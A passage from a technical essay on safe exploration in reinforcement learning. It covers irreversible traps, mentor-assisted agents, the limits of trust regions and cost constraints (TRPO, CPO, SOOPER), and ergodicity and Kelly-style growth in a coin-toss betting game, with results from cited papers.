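The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose a robot presses a red button ten times and then never again. Another environment could be identical to the real one except that an eleventh press brings maximal reward for ever. The robot cannot tell the two apart without pressing again, so it would stop after ten presses there too and fall short of the optimum. A robot that becomes optimal in every environment must therefore press the button infinitely often. If each press has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 10,000 presses is about 0.005%.

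An agent that weighs the likely benefit of exploring can stop exploring when the benefit becomes too small. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½, while another may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown step or may never do so. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the first step raises the expected scaled return from 0.5 to 0.5875. If an attempt at step 100 fails, the probability that the action will ever give a reward of 1 is about 1%, and another attempt is no longer worthwhile. This agent is not asymptotically optimal, but it doesn't have to try everything.

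### How far the theorem applies to a particular task

The theorem depends on the agent considering every computable environment. The designer of a warehouse robot can rule out an environment in which the eleventh collision brings endless reward, and a robot with that knowledge has no reason to test for it. The theorem also concerns an infinite run, so it gives no estimate of the risk during a month of training. It does not apply to TRPO or CPO, because neither is guaranteed to reach the optimum in every environment.

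Cohen and colleagues regard the theory's generality as a strength. They argue that advanced agents in the real world will not face small, fully observed problems, so better AI will not remove the difficulty. Restricting the theory to small problems would not remove it either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with only three states. One action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, but nothing indicates which is which, so the agent can only guess. A guarantee for a particular task therefore requires some prior knowledge of its dangers, or someone to ask.

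### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so. When it keeps control, it follows the policy that looks best under its current beliefs. They prove that the probability of handing over tends to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Mentee can still enter a trap while acting on a mistaken belief, so these results don't guarantee safety.

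The test environment for Mentee was a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study agents that can ask a mentor for help, and the total probability that they cause a catastrophe. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is almost certain to cause one, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help tends to zero as the planned run gets longer, and so does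 its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor.

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this result to total reward in problems with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. The agent learns to predict the mentor's actions. It acts on a prediction only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough state, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also asks at random times, to improve its predictions.

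They measure regret against a mentor who starts from the same state and acts throughout, so a trap that only the agent falls into counts in full. For a run of T steps, the regret and the number of questions both grow at most in proportion to

T^( 1 − 1/(2n + 2) )

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor in the regret. Here n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The proof bounds how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's because of wrong actions. This drift shrinks as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), and it can cost at most about T in reward.

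The share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls very slowly when states have many dimensions. If we ignore constants, an agent that takes a million steps asks on about 3% of them when the dimension n is 1, and on 53% when n = 10. With n = 10, the share would fall to 10% only after 10²² steps.

The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state and can measure exactly how far that state is from those it has asked the mentor about, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Advice for one state must also apply to similar states, as advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually would to a 3.1 mm spot. The class of possible mentor policies must be especially simple, unless the transitions are random enough. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

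Without a mentor, the agent needs some other safe choice. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or follow an existing policy whose reward may be arbitrarily bad. It follows the policy only on inputs that are fairly close to familiar ones and that past results have not shown to be harmful. The average regret per step tends to zero if inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution and similar inputs give similar rewards. This model has no trap states, because actions do not affect later inputs. It also assumes that doing nothing is safe, but a car in the fast lane could crash if its controller did nothing.

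### What a trust region or cost limit adds

A trust region does give some protection against irreversible harm, and it needs no ergodicity. Suppose the old policy never causes such harm. Run the old and new policies with the same random numbers, as in the proof of the TRPO bound. Nothing can go wrong before they first choose different actions, so the probability that the new policy causes harm within H steps is at most

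H · (average TV distance over the old policy's first H steps)

With δ = 0.01, the average TV distance can reach 0.07, and the bound exceeds 1 by the fifteenth step. Guaranteeing a risk below 1% over 1,000 steps would require an average distance below 0.00001, which corresponds to a trust-region radius of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each later update could add the same risk again. Larger updates may well be harmless, but whether an untried action is harmless or fatal cannot be determined from the old policy's data.

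CPO's cost limit has the same gap. If no run has ever ended in a crater and nothing else incurs a cost, the measured costs and the estimated cost gradient are all zero, so CPO takes an ordinary TRPO step. Even a batch of 50,000 steps without an accident, the size Achiam and colleagues used in several experiments, is compatible at 95% confidence with a rate as high as 6 accidents per 100,000 steps. At that rate, the next batch would have a 95% chance of containing an accident. An accident in a simulator would provide the missing data, but on a physical robot it could end the training. Even with good data, CPO limits only the average cost over many runs.

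### Safe initial policies, risk models and simulators

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that trust-region methods scale well but often neglect how to collect informative data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy that already meets the cost limit. This policy may come from a simulator or existing data. During each real run, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, SOOPER switches to the cautious policy.

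For example, ignoring discounting, if the limit is 10 and the run has already accumulated a cost of 6, the agent may take an action with an estimated further cost of 3, but not one with an estimate of 5. The estimate comes from a learned model of the environment and includes a penalty where the model is uncertain. SOOPER therefore gives an untried action a high estimated cost, whereas CPO may estimate its cost as zero.

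SOOPER trains new policies inside the learned model, where a crash does no damage. A simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the future reward under that policy. This encourages the agent to find safe behaviour that yields more reward.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy meets the limit on expected cost in every episode. They also prove that the total shortfall from the best permitted return grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proofs assume that the initial policy is safe, that the environment changes smoothly, and that the model's range of uncertainty includes the truth. The first assumption could fail if the initial policy came from a simulator that leaves out icy roads.

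SOOPER stayed within its cost limits on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the initial policy. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the initial policy's reward and met the cost limit throughout. Wendl and colleagues did not compare it with TRPO or CPO. The method relies on a reset after each episode, and they leave learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

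## One long run compared with the average of many runs

An agent that never resets has only one run, so high rewards in other possible runs do not benefit it. But the return J(π) is an average over all possible runs. Baumann and colleagues argue that this makes J(π) a poor objective whenever that average differs from what one agent receives over a long run. They name medicine, finance and robotics as fields where the single agent's performance often matters most.

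### When the two averages agree

Rewards are ergodic, as defined in the first section, if the average over many runs at every step equals the average along one endless run. If the average over runs only approaches the endless-run average as the step number grows, the rewards are asymptotically ergodic.

The two theorems that link these properties to a policy's Markov chain assume finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current transition. If an ergodic chain starts from its stationary distribution, its expected reward is the same at every step, and by the law of large numbers the long-run average reward along one run equals that expected reward. An aperiodic chain with one recurrent class may only approach its stationary distribution, so the second theorem establishes only asymptotic ergodicity.

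A chain can be ergodic when its rewards are not. Under the fast policy from the first section, a running machine always earns 2 at the first step, but the long-run average is 4/3, so the rewards are only asymptotically ergodic. Constant rewards are ergodic even if the chain is not. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) wrongly give an ergodic chain that earns 1 or −1 at random as another example of non-ergodic rewards. The variance of the total reward grows without limit, as they say, but the variance of the average over N steps is 1/N, so the average tends to the expected reward of zero.

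### A favourable bet that ruins most players

Neither theorem covers a game in which the size of each reward depends on past rewards. Suppose a player starts with 100 and stakes a share F of current wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake to the player's wealth, and tails subtracts 40% of it. The reward is the change in wealth. Including wealth in the state makes the process Markov again, but wealth has no stationary distribution.

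Expected wealth after T rounds is 100·(1 + 0.05F)ᵀ, so it is highest when the player stakes everything, and then grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply that player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long run, heads and tails are about equally common, so wealth typically shrinks by about 5% a round. For any stake, the typical growth factor per round is

√( (1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) ) = √( 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F² )

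Long-run growth is highest at a stake of F = 0.25, where wealth grows by 0.62% a round. At F = 0.5 wealth does not grow, and any larger stake leads to ruin in the long run. The Kelly criterion, named after Kelly's 1956 paper, is the rule of choosing the stake with the highest long-run growth.

*Ergodicity economics: a primer*, a post on Jason Collins's blog, simulates 10,000 players who each start with $100 and bet all their money in each of 100 rounds. Mean final wealth was $16,697, with one player holding 70% of the total, but the median was $0.52 and 86% of players ended with less than $100.

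In 2023, Baumann and colleagues let PPO choose the stake in each round. They trained it for 100,000 episodes, then tested the policy in 100 runs of 1,000 rounds. They repeated this with two other rewards, the change in the logarithm of wealth and the change in a function learned from data.

| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
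| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in the learned function | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The first policy's median result was about as bad as that of a constant stake of 69%. Both alternatives made the typical player much richer, though a constant stake of 25% would have given a median of about 50,000. The means are unreliable because they depend on a few lucky runs. When the researchers tested the first policy a million times, its mean rose from 115 to about 48,000. Results also varied between training runs, and agents trained on log wealth sometimes learned to stake nothing.

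The logarithm works because it turns multiplication into addition. If the player always stakes the same fraction F of their wealth, each round changes log wealth by either ln(1 + 0.5F) or ln(1 − 0.4F), however much wealth they have. These changes are ergodic, so the policy with the highest expected change also has the highest growth in a single long run. A function that makes the changes ergodic is called an ergodicity transformation.

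To learn one from data, Baumann and colleagues record a run and estimate the average squared change in wealth, v(w), at each level of wealth w. The transformation is then

h(w) = ∫ dw / √v(w)

which makes typical changes in h about equally large at every level of wealth. If the player stakes everything, v(w) is 0.205w², so h is proportional to ln w. The method can therefore find the logarithm without knowing the rules of the game. The transformation has to suit the game, though. With an exponential transformation common in risk-averse reinforcement learning, PPO learned to stake nothing.

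### The delivery robot

The other main example in the 2026 paper is a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. A direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90, but each trip has a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The direct route is better for a single trip, with an expected 89.1 points, but a robot that always takes it will eventually be destroyed.

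This comparison of single trips leaves out the deliveries that a destroyed robot can no longer make. An expected discounted sum includes them. With a discount factor γ per trip, the two policies are worth

direct: 89.1/(1 − 0.99γ)  safe: 80/(1 − γ)

The safe route is better once the discount factor γ exceeds 0.92. At γ = 0.9 the expected discounted return is 817 for the direct route and 800 for the safe route, but at γ = 0.99 it is 4,477 for the direct route and 8,000 for the safe route. Without discounting, always taking the safe route is better over 23 or more trips.

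The required horizon is longer if the algorithm discounts each time step, because the direct route also allows twice as many trips in the same time. The safe route has the higher expected discounted return only if γ exceeds about 0.9992 per step, so TRPO with the usual 0.99 would favour the direct route. The long-run average reward has no such threshold. A robot that always takes the direct route has one recurrent class, "destroyed", so by the second theorem its rewards are asymptotically ergodic and both averages are zero. Optimising the expected average reward would therefore favour the safe route.

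A longer horizon makes the problem worse in the coin toss. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth for any number of rounds, and its advantage grows with every round. If γ is at least 0.953, the expected discounted sum of the gains is infinite. The robot's expected return falls when its risk of destruction rises, but in the coin toss a few enormous gains outweigh the losses in all the other runs. Baumann and colleagues note that average-reward methods have the same problem in this game, because they also take an expectation.

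### Does expected utility already cover this?

The coin toss comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. Its critics reply that economists do not assume people maximise expected wealth. In expected utility theory, a person maximises the expected value of a utility function, which describes how much each level of wealth is worth to them. *The Peters Paradox*, a post on the economist Roger Farmer's website, points out that a person with logarithmic utility would refuse to stake everything. The table shows the best constant stake for each of four utility functions. These stakes do not depend on the number of rounds.

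| Utility of wealth w | Best stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 100% | 5% | −5.1% |
| √w | 50% | 2.5% | 0 |
| ln w | 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% |
| −1/w | 12.5% | 0.62% | 0.47% |

Expected utility theory therefore recommends the growth-maximising stake for only one of these functions, the logarithmic one. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows that when money is divided between a safe and a risky asset, the two theories likewise agree only if utility is logarithmic.

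Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, add that expected utility needs no assumption about ergodicity, since it can apply to a choice made only once. They also describe a case where maximising growth seems absurd. One process multiplies wealth by 0.001 in every round. The other multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The first has the higher average growth rate because the rare disaster in the second is so extreme. But after three rounds, a person who started with $10,000 would have almost nothing under the first process, and under the second would have a chance above 99.9% of holding $10 million. The example depends on a short horizon, where the case for maximising long-run growth is weak, but real decisions often have short horizons.

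In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) prove that the two theories agree when the utility function is the ergodicity transformation for the way wealth changes. Utility is then linear if wealth changes by fixed amounts and logarithmic if it changes by percentages. In their view, this explains where a utility function comes from, whereas expected utility theory takes it as given. It also leads to the prediction that people's apparent attitude to risk should change when the rules governing their wealth change.

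The evidence for this prediction is disputed. In one experiment, participants made 312 choices with additive changes in wealth and 312 with multiplicative ones, and were more cautious in the multiplicative part. Doctor and colleagues object that the experiment paid out only ten random rounds from each part, and that multiplicative gambles are harder to assess, which could make people cautious. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue that no general theory of such decisions can leave out psychology. Hulme and colleagues (2023) reply that Ford and Kay misunderstand the theory, and that laboratory experiments support it where its predictions differ from those of expected utility.

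This dispute matters less in reinforcement learning because the designer chooses the reward. Rewarding changes in log wealth is both an ergodicity transformation and a choice of logarithmic utility. An expectation can express this goal, as the economists say, but an agent rewarded with raw gains will not pursue it, as Baumann and colleagues say.

### Remedies and their tests

Apart from the coin toss, the evidence for the proposed remedies comes from small simulations. In 2023, Baumann and colleagues added a learned transformation to REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and tested it on a pole balanced on a cart and a two-jointed arm. They changed the length of the pole or of one arm segment after training, and ran each method five times. The transformation helped slightly with the pole, and only the transformed version still worked with the arm after the change. These tests measure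 robustness to changes in the machine, not performance in one long run. The method also has to record a whole run before each update.

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid learning a transformation by maximising a weighted mix of the expected return and an estimate of the long-run growth rate. The estimate adds up the rewards over N steps and takes the Nth root of the total, keeping its sign. For most weights, this raised the median score on the cart-pole task and on a simulated lunar landing. But N was only 5 for cart-pole and 2 for the lunar landing, so the estimate probably did not capture long-run growth. On the cart-pole task, where each balanced step earns 1, the estimate is 1.38 whenever the pole stays up for five steps, whatever happens later.

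Another approach, temporal training, keeps the original rewards but makes the agent repeat the same choice many times within an episode. Baumann and colleagues report that it improved results in the coin toss. The true expectation still favours staking everything, but over many rounds the runs that produce enormous fortunes become so rare that training hardly ever includes one. The method therefore seems to depend on limited data.

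Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, address a different problem, how an agent can keep adapting while avoiding bad outcomes. Their objective is the long-run average of a risk measure, such as the mean of the worst 5% of per-step rewards, which the agent can estimate from a limited stretch of recent experience. In 50 runs of a two-state task, the agent moved to the safer state when its setting changed from risk-neutral to risk-averse. In another 10 runs, it switched to whichever state was better as the rewards changed. The theory assumes either that each policy has a single recurrent class or that any state can be reached from any other under some policy. It also assumes finitely many states, so it does not cover the coin toss, where the number of possible wealth levels is unlimited.

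### What this means for TRPO and CPO

The TRPO and CPO theorems bound expected discounted sums for any Markov chain. Even on an ergodic chain, the discounted total differs from run to run, because discounting gives much of the weight to early rewards, which vary by chance. An update that raises the expected total, J(π), can therefore make most runs worse. In a coin-toss game with a fixed number of rounds, raising the stake from 25% to 50% of wealth counts as an improvement because it raises expected wealth, but it reduces typical growth to zero. CPO's cost limit also applies to the average over runs, so some later methods limit the probability of a high cost instead.

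The average-reward bound of Zhang and Ross comes closer to a guarantee for a single agent. Under its assumptions, the average reward over one infinite run equals ρ(π) with probability one, so an update that does not lower ρ(π) does not lower the agent's long-run average.

Changing the reward can achieve something similar for TRPO. If the coin-toss agent chooses from a fixed set of stakes and its reward is the change in log wealth, every reward lies between −0.51 and 0.41, and the problem needs only one state. J(π) is then the long-run growth rate divided by 1 − γ. An update that satisfies TRPO's improvement bound cannot lower this growth rate, and a single endless run attains it with probability one.
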